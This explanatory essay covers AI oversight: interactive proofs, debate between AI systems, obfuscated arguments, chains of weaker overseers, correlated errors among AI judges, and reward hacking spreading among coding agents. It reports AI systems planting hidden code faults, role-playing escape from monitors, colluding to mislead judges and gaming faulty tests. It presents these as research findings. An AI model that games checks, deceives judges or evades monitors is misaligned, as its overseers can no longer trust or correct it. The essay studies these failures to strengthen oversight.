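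On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results that a Claude model had found about lattice cryptography. This kind of encryption hides secrets behind geometric problems in hundreds of dimensions, and is meant to withstand quantum computers. Three papers supported the security of some lattice systems, and one described a new attack. Lean had checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). But people whose data depended on lattice cryptography also needed to know whether the attack broke the systems they used.

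According to the main theorem, a quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which covers a huge range of running times. For a problem of size *n* = 1,024, log₂ *n* is 10. An attack that takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)² steps would then take 2¹⁰⁰, while one with the exponent (log₂ *n*)³ would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Both are quasi-polynomial, but the second is hardly better than trying 2¹⁰²⁴ possibilities one by one. Someone also has to work out whether the systems in use have the structure that the attack requires.

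A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, took on these questions. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two US standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had made its own assessment and remained confident in its standards.

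Since Lean had already checked the proofs, the cryptographers could presumably concentrate on what the theorems implied, which required knowledge of the field. No kernel can check a forecast that an attack will improve, because the forecast isn't a theorem. If the panel was wrong about this, a reader would have to find out from other cryptographers or from a better attack.

### When proofs arrive faster than people can read them

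Mathematicians disagree about how much of their work a certificate can replace. In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, the real goal is understanding, and solving a problem is only a proxy for it. The proxy used to be good, because a person who proved a hard theorem had nearly always learned something to pass on.

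The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that authors now also use the proof assistant Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. This helps establish who was first, but it weakens the incentive to explain the proof at all.

Enthusiasts have proposed formalising all known mathematics as fast as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the goal but think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The classification of finite simple groups illustrates one danger. If nobody checks a definition and it is slightly wrong, the proof checker will still accept thousands of later theorems that rest on it, even though none of them means quite what it appears to.

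STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone furthest in testing whether authors understand their own papers. The committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

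The video tests something Lean can't, though it is a much weaker test. An author could rehearse an explanation an AI system wrote, and a reviewer with dozens of videos to watch may not notice. Voevodsky found the mistake in his lemma while lecturing to Deligne, who was checking every step. STOC's reviewers are unlikely to have time to check 1,665 papers that closely.

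## Can a weak judge, in theory, hold a far stronger party to the truth?

Lean's kernel can check a proof no matter how able its author is, because the author must write out every step. Many claims come without such a proof, so computer scientists have asked how much a judge could learn by questioning the claimant instead. In an interactive proof, a claimant of unlimited ability tries to convince a judge who has only modest computing power and trusts nothing the claimant says.

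### A colour-blind judge and two balls

Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look the same to her, and a claimant says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the claimant can always answer correctly. If the colours are the same, he can only guess, and is right half the time. The probability that a false claim survives *k* rounds is therefore 1/2^*k*, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. This is true however clever the claimant is, because identical balls give him no evidence of whether she swapped them.

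But a claimant with two red balls can pass every round if there is a mirror behind the judge or a faint scratch on one ball. Cleverer claimants are better at noticing such clues, so the capability gap matters again unless the judge controls the setting.

### What can one claimant prove, or two?

Judges can settle much harder questions in this way. A "modest amount of computing" means a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go, on a board of any size, if the rules limit the number of turns. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a judge with a modest amount of computing can settle every problem in PSPACE by questioning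 one claimant with unlimited computing, with as small a chance of error as she likes.

The judge can catch a lie by asking questions that spread it. Suppose a grid holds four numbers, and the number in row *x* and column *y* is 2 + 3*x* + *y* − 2*xy*, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The rows add up to 5 and 9, so the total is 14. A claimant who says 15 has to give at least one false row total, for example by saying the rows add up to 6 and 9. If the judge checked one row at random, she would miss this lie half the time.

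Instead, she treats the two row totals as points on a straight line, at positions 0 and 1, and picks a random position up to a million, say 700. The true line, 5 + 4*x*, gives 2,805 there, while the claimant's line, 6 + 3*x*, gives 2,106. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false total for one row makes the claimant's line wrong at nearly every position. The claimant now has to defend 2,106, and the judge does the same with the columns. This leaves one value of the formula, at a random row and column, which she can work out herself. With 2¹⁰⁰ numbers and a similar formula, she would need 100 rounds, and a lie would survive at most one time in 10,000. Shamir's proof uses a more elaborate version of this method.

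A second claimant helps if the two can't communicate during questioning, which is also why police interview suspects separately. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that a limited judge with two such claimants can settle every problem in NEXP. These are the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. For a question 100 letters long, the proof might have 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far too many for anyone to read. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and most experts believe it is larger.

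One claimant could invent each part of such a proof as the judge asks about it. With two claimants, the judge can ask the first about many parts and the second about one of them. The second doesn't know what the first was asked, so they risk contradicting each other unless both are describing the same proof. If their answers would differ on one part in ten, the judge catches them 10% of the time with one comparison and more than 99% of the time with 50. The claimants may plan together beforehand, but the test fails if they can secretly communicate during the questioning, which is hard to rule out when they are programs on connected computers.

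### Letting a rival find the lie

These theorems apply to questions with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem is false when the answer depends on a "black box", which answers questions but has inner workings nobody can use. They treat human judgment as a black box. The judge could ask about row 700 of the grid because the formula has a value there, but a lawyer's opinions of the two clauses in a contract don't define an opinion of a nonexistent clause 700.

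A rival can make up for this. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge. They describe a way to settle disputes about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit, and the same method works for a simpler sum. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers in a table:

1. Alice states the total, and Bob says it is wrong.
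2. Alice gives a separate total for each half of the table. The judge checks that the two add up to what Alice said before.
3. Bob picks the half whose total he says is false.
4. They repeat the last two steps with that half, then with half of that, and so on. After ten rounds one number is left, and the judge looks it up.

If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her halves must be wrong, so Bob can always pick a false half, and the judge catches her at the end. If Alice is honest, every figure she gives is right, and Bob loses whichever halves he picks. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number instead of adding all 1,024. A table of a trillion numbers would take 40 rounds.

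The last step could just as well be a human judgment, such as whether one clause of a contract is fair. Irving and colleagues showed that a limited judge of a debate can settle every problem in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. Barnes and Christiano extended this to NEXP in *Debate update* by letting each debater question a separate copy of the other from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since.

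The judge doesn't have to read much, either. In one method from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has about a billion simple steps, the judge reads 33 bits: 30 for the step's location, two for its inputs and one for its result.

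The judge relies on Bob to point to the half that contains the error. If he is secretly helping Alice, he will point to a correct half, and the judge will accept a false total after what looked like a thorough check. Irving and colleagues therefore make debate a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and the two could agree on consistent-sounding lies.

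Bob also has to be about as capable as Alice, even though the judge can be far weaker than both debaters. If Bob knows the total is wrong but not where the error is, he has to guess in every round, and he will find a single wrong number only one time in 1,024. AI debaters can be made equally capable by using two copies of the same model, though copies presumably share blind spots.

### When nobody can find the flaw

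Debate may still fail when both sides are equally able. When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She chooses a number *X* and argues that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't reliably say which without locating the factors, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. He is no better off if Alice keeps splitting the ranges, and the small range the judge ends up checking will almost certainly contain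 no factor.

The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say this about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate, since an honest debater could explain that finding factors is known to be hard. In the physics debates, they found nothing similar that an honest debater could point to.

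Alice can construct these arguments without knowing where they go wrong. She supports her answer with a plausible claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way. If her answer is wrong, at least one of ten such claims is almost certainly false, but she doesn't know which, so Bob couldn't find the false claim even by reading her mind.

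This also happens without dishonesty. Carlos Simpson was in Bob's position when he argued against Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem but could not find the mistake in its proof.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could check themselves. Checking steps at random works if an argument is short, or if it fails only when many steps are wrong. If just one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, 30 random checks have a 3% chance of finding it. If it takes at least 100 wrong steps to make the argument fail, 30 checks of a failed argument have a 96% chance of finding an error.

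### Writing everything out

One reply is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob then goes through it line by line, and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call this doubly-efficient debate. In it, an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of work, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

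The method also allows for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because, she says, 75% of people would agree that it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The number of people needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with the square of how sensitive the conclusion is to small shifts in opinion, so an argument ten times as sensitive needs about a hundred times as many judgments.

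This works only if both debaters predict human judgments accurately and the argument is short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an AI system's own reasoning can be quite short even when the version a human could check is far too long for the system to produce.

### Arguments that can survive small errors

Prover–estimator debate avoids writing everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a part for further debate and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns points only if she is right. A human judges the last claim.

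Suppose Alice has hidden one false part among ten, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. He can still say that the whole claim is false, because one false part makes it false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller parts in the next round, he will be about one point off, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

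But Bob could give the same estimates when all ten parts are true, and Alice would have trouble winning then too. She needs an argument that still holds if a few parts are slightly doubtful. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
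| Two thirds of studies support a drug, and the majority decides | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support it, and the majority decides | 50 |
| 100 steps that must all be right | 100 |

In the first case, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, whereas in the second, one wrong study would be enough.

Dishonest arguments still fail on average when stability is missing, so an overseer who uses this method gives up some true answers rather than accepting false ones. It is not yet known how many true answers are lost. Mathematical proofs, for example, usually need every step. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the method didn't solve the examples in her original post.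 Irving agreed that more experiments were needed, and told another reader that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the mistake.

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler method for the same kind of argument in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, or pick a part to dispute. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the studies support her, and Bob picks one of those at random, he has about a 25% chance of picking one that doesn't. If she relies on only 50 out of 99, he can win by pointing out that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors.

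Suppose the debate goes five levels deep, with 99 parts at each level and a ρ of 4. A single run has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a lie, so about 4,700 runs catch it 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean examining 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims. Under this method, each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does, on every question and not only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better on these problems.

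A judge doesn't need the rival if the answer is stable enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that the judge can question a single claimant, even about a computation that relies on human judgments, if the answer would stay the same when a small fraction of those judgments were wrong. Questioning one claimant also works if the judgments follow a simple enough formula, as the numbers in the grid did, but human opinions seldom do.

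### What if the judge makes mistakes?

In most of these theorems, the judge carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models a person who questions an AI system and sometimes makes mistakes. The person accepts a claim after it has passed a set number of checks, and rejects it as soon as it fails one.

Some checks work much better than others. Suppose an AI system has drawn up a conference schedule that has to meet 50 requirements, and the schedule breaks exactly one. Checking one requirement at random finds the problem only 2% of the time, so the organiser might as well check all 50.

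The judge has a better test for multiplying tables of numbers, because the test spreads errors much as Shamir's method does. To check that *A* × *B* = *C*, the judge fills a single column *r* with random zeros and ones and compares *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, instead of the billion needed to multiply *A* by *B* in the standard way.

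More checks aren't always better when people are fallible. Suppose a false claim passes each check 50% of the time, while a true one passes 98% of the time because the judge occasionally makes a mistake.

| Checks required | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 92% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 67% |

To accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, the judge must make exactly five checks. A slightly less careful judge could not meet both targets with any number of checks.

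Zhang and colleagues prove that their limit on false acceptances holds for any strategy the AI system might use, but someone has to supply the two error rates for each task. The paper's simulations used a second AI system as the judge, so they provide no evidence about how often people make mistakes. The rates also have to hold throughout the conversation, even after the AI system has had a chance to confuse or tire the human judge.

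### Do human institutions meet the assumptions?

Some disputes resemble the one over the sum of 1,024 numbers. If a company and an auditor disagree about total deposits, they can narrow the disagreement to one account, then to one transaction, and look up the bank record. A dispute over a general's plan can't be narrowed to a record like this. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The Peraire-Bueno jurors got stuck at the last step because they had no settled standard to apply.

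Systematic errors are a more serious problem than occasional slips. Suppose the judge in the table example always misreads a 7 as a 1. Alice can understate any total by 6 and always put the error on a 7, and repeating the debate won't expose her. The mock jurors who missed certain flaws in scientific studies had weaknesses of this kind, and a skilled advocate would exploit them. Irving has acknowledged that systematic human bias can make debate fail. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the extreme case of a judge with no ability, who chooses between two opposing answers at random.

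The judge also has to check a rival's objection rather than treat it as one more opinion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped AI judges only when they treated the critic's objections as claims to check and the critic was better than they were at spotting wrong answers.

Human overseers often control the setting only partly. Venice's lotteries and a tax office's random audits resemble the judge's secret coin, because the people they restrain can't predict them. Schön, by contrast, made his devices where no colleague was watching. Courts can question witnesses separately, but they can't stop witnesses from talking before the trial, and they can't hold the same trial thousands of times.

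An AI developer can run identical copies of a system, question them separately, erase what they remember and start again. This control may make these theorems suit AI systems better than people, provided the system can't tamper with the computers that run the test. Irving and colleagues warn that a strong enough debater might hack the debate so that both sides win forever.

None of this tells the judge which questions to ask, so it wouldn't have exposed the fraud at FTX before somebody suspected it.

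### The conditions

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists several assumptions that an AI developer would need to defend, including good human input, stable arguments and a way to avoid obfuscated ones. Taken together, the theorems remove the gap between judge and claimant as an obstacle only under conditions like these:

1. The question has a definite answer, and the dispute can end in a check that the judge is able to do.
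2. The judge's errors on that check are rare enough, and the stronger party can't steer the dispute towards cases she gets wrong.
3. The judge controls the setting. The stronger party can't predict her random choices, alter the records she relies on or tamper with the procedure.
4. If the method uses a rival, the two really are opposed. If it relies on separate questioning, the parties can't communicate while it lasts.
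5. A rival who has to find the flaw can do so with a feasible amount of work, which usually means being about as capable as the claimant. Otherwise the argument must be stable enough that a false conclusion requires many false parts.

The ball test needs only the first three, so it works no matter how much more capable the claimant is than the judge. Debate also needs the last two, and it can fail if no equally capable party is willing to oppose the most capable one.

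## What happens in AI experiments when the gap widens and overseers are added?

Researchers have tested oversight methods by having a weak AI model oversee a stronger one on a task with a known answer, and varying the gap in ability or the number of overseers. The weak model stands in for a person, but may fail in ways that people don't. Still, these experiments can measure things that the theorems about debate assume, such as how often a judge errs and whether a rival debater finds the flaw in an argument.

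### Four contests between unequal models

Engels and colleagues had models of different abilities play four games against each other. In each game, one side tries to get past an overseer.

| Game | The overseer's job | Who gains more from greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to find and vote out a secret killer among them | the villagers |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after three rounds of argument | the judge |
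| Backdoor code | An auditor looks for a hidden fault that the other model planted in a short program | the model planting the fault |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping, in a role-play refereed by a third model | the monitor |

Engels and colleagues measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. For each game, they fitted a line relating models' skill to this rating, with a slope in the middle and a plateau at each end. Skill ratings in the game of counting to 21 followed this shape. The forecasts for the four oversight games assume that skill keeps rising without reaching the upper plateau.

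In three of the games, overseers improved faster than their opponents as both became more capable. The code game was the exception because more capable models were more likely to produce a program that worked as intended. They did not hide faults better, since the auditor caught them in working programs about as often as it caught weaker models.

### Chains of overseers

The paper's best-known figures are for chains of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model is trusted to oversee a still stronger one, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the chain works is the product of the chances for each check.

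Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer, and the rules of an invented game are worth 400 points to the overseer. In a single contest, the two cancel and the overseer wins 50% of the time. Putting one model in between creates a chain of two links, each with a gap of only 200 points. Each overseer then wins 76% of the time, and both win 58% of the time. Adding more links lowers the figure, to 56% with three and 52% with four. If the rules favour neither side, a chain only lowers the success rate, from 9% in a single contest to 6% with two links.

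For their own games, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of links for a total gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A single contest is a chain with one link, so by the same fitted lines a lone overseer would do no better than this. The chances of success generally fall as the gap grows. A judge in Debate would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, so Debate's large lead over the rest is less impressive than it looks.

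Mafia sets five overseers against one opponent, but it is weak evidence about how much numbers help, because Engels and colleagues never varied the number of villagers, and one model played all five, so their mistakes probably overlapped. The villagers' 13.5% win rate is also surprisingly low. Under the paper's rules, if the villagers ignored the discussion and drew lots each day to decide whom to remove, the first draw would find the killer one time in six. If it missed, a killing that night would leave four players, and the second draw would succeed one time in four. The villagers would win 38% of games this way, or 47% if the game began with a killing, although the paper says that random players almost never win games like this. At this gap, the villagers seem to do worse by discussing and voting than they would by drawing lots.

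For comparison, the US standard for nuclear reactors is less than one core-damaging accident in 10,000 years of operation. Even a much better chain would be risky if developers had to rely on one repeatedly. If each attempt succeeded 90% of the time and a failure meant losing control for good, developers would have less than a 50% chance of still being in control after seven attempts.

Engels and colleagues list several reasons to be cautious about these forecasts, which come from simple games. The models deceived because they were instructed to, not because training had given them a motive. People would often have found the planted faults obvious. Describing an escape in a role-play is much easier than carrying one out, and the links in a real chain may not succeed or fail independently. The figures are therefore evidence that the rules of a contest matter, but weaker evidence that oversight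 at this gap would fail nine times in ten.

### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

Early results on debate were mixed. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who couldn't see the relevant evidence, while Kenton and colleagues found weak or no effects when judges could see everything. A debater who quotes a hidden passage gives the judge new information, but that doesn't show the judge has become better at checking arguments.

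Elasky and colleagues therefore let the judge see everything. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the solver's side. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers.

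The table shows how much the judge's score changed, on a 0 to 100 scale that weighs right and wrong answers equally. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Each solves alone | Change with a critic | Judge checked: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
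| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings but made no reliable difference in the last two. In those two, unlike the first three, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them.

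The method worked despite a large gap. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it became a much better judge of answers from a model that solved five in eight. To use a critic's objection to a puzzle answer, a judge may only need to look at the square where the proposed rule fails.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Levett and Kovera's mock jurors did worse, becoming more sceptical of good and bad studies alike after hearing an opposing expert. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. On the programming problems, a second model arguing for its own solution also added almost nothing, which suggests the judges needed opposition rather than more argument.

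The judges who benefited ended up within about three points of the critic's own score, so they had in effect adopted its judgment. That helps only if someone can supply a capable, honest critic. In these experiments the solver wasn't trying to deceive anyone and the critic was free to agree, so they tested whether judges could catch mistakes rather than lies. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, and the gain in the first one fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

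Jiang and colleagues tested weaker judges on expert-level questions where two stronger models disagreed and at least one was right. After a standard debate, the judges chose the right answer 49.2% of the time, about the same as chance. This rose to 62.1% when the models instead tried to find the exact point they disagreed on and could change their minds. But this method assumes that both models are broadly honest. Two dishonest models could agree on a false answer, and the judge would then see no disagreement that might reveal the error.

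### Splitting a verdict into small facts

A weak judge can also divide the checking, much as several people might divide a sudoku grid. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, describe a system that does this for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as making bookings. It works in three steps:

1. A language model breaks the user's request into small facts to check.
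2. It finds each fact in the record of what the agent did, ignoring the agent's explanations.
3. A logic program, which can't be talked into anything, works out whether the facts satisfy the request.

Suppose a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel from the day the flight lands. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel booking starts a day early. A judge reading a long, confidently worded report might miss this error, but a program that compares the two dates will catch it.

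With this system, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy. But the test treated the majority vote of three leading models as the correct answer, so the 90% measures agreement with that vote rather than the truth. An agent that could falsify the record would presumably still escape detection. The method also needs someone to list the right facts, which is easy for a hotel booking but hard for a general's plan.

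### Nine judges and the best of the nine

An overseer can add more judges instead of giving one judge better help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven model families, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On the main test, the models decided whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

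| Test | Majority of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first set, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. Because the judges' errors were correlated, the actual panel scored 22 points lower and had the 2.2 effective votes mentioned earlier. The last four judges together added only about 0.2 of a vote. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, though such errors would have been very rare if the judges had erred independently.

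Giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed hardly any of the gap. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either, since in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the judges came from different companies. Using the best single model would be simpler, but an overseer needs questions with known answers to identify it.

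The paper also estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. It simulated these panels by drawing ten answers at random for each question from the 100 that people had given, and it treated all the people as interchangeable, which favours them in the comparison. Using the people's own majority to define the right answer also favours them, because it hides mistakes that most people share but not those that most models share. People may well be more independent than these models, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

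### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Using more capable judges may not solve the problem, because their errors tend to be more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after allowing for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

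Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar trend with a simpler measure: how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, which had more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when the models came from different companies.

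*Agreement Overstates Evidence* extends this to newer models. Its judges chose the better of two answers to the same request. The table gives results for 400 requests.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a member | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
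| The 6 frontier and 5 small models together | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models shared mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The mistakes of small and frontier models overlapped much less, so mixing them doubled the number of effective votes. But the mixed panel was less accurate than the three leading models because its members made many more ordinary mistakes. On a second set of requests, where the leading models were right only 71% of the time, the mixed panel beat them by 71.3% to 68.0%. Adding weaker judges can therefore help when the best ones are often wrong.

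Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this convergence. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key for two-option questions are wrong, and two judges each err independently on a random 5% of questions. Each judge will be marked wrong 7.7% of the time, often on questions where both gave the right answer and the key is wrong. Their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33, although their real errors are uncorrelated. The problem is worse for more accurate judges, because mistakes in the key account for more of their apparent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested the effect of altering up to 10% of the key at random and found little change, but only for the small models, which were already wrong on more than a third of the questions. The convergence may well be real, but its size among the best models is hard to measure.

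AI judges are also biased toward models similar to themselves. When Goel and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to mark other models' answers, it marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

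A judge that marks answers against its own also tends to underrate a model more able than itself. Suppose the judge would get seven of ten questions right, and the model gets the same seven and two more. The judge will mark those two wrong, and may mark the model's one real mistake as correct if it made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found this pattern across leaderboards, with judges overrating models weaker than themselves and underrating stronger ones.

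### A different model as a checker

A second model can still help catch a first model's errors even if their errors overlap. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a way to do this that takes little compute. The second model reads the first model's answer without writing its own, and the method measures the probability the second model assigns to each word. If the first model writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that gives "1941" a high probability will give "1942" a low one.

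In one test on multiple-choice knowledge questions, the model Qwen-7B checked answers from OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another developer. Given a right and a wrong answer, the check rated the wrong one more suspicious about 90% of the time. OLMo's own uncertainty did no better than chance, because OLMo was often confident in wrong answers. Averaged over 15 pairs of models, the figures were 73% for the checker and 59% for the answering model's own uncertainty. A larger gap in ability between the two models didn't make the check work better on these questions, so Gorbett and Jana attributed its success to differences in how developers had built the models.

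This supports using varied overseers, but it doesn't show a weak overseer catching a stronger model. Qwen was the same size as OLMo but answered 72% of the questions correctly, against OLMo's 56%. The checker was the more accurate model in every pair the paper highlights. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger checker did help. The method also relies on the checker having some idea of the right answer, so it would probably flag a brilliant, correct answer that the checker didn't expect.

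Differences between models can help in training, too. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gains were larger when the two models made different mistakes. The smaller models were useful despite being weaker overall because they had some knowledge that the larger ones lacked.

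### When agents learn to cheat from each other

The experiments so far concern overseers who unintentionally make the same mistakes. An overseer may also rely on the overseen parties to check or report each other, in which case how those parties behave as a group matters.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program that would be tested automatically, but one test was faulty, and no correct program could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

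In the first experiments, 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. Among agents who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% did, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All these agents ran on the same model, so testing it alone would have given a very misleading picture of how it behaved in a team. The team instructions also contributed to the cheating, because they said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

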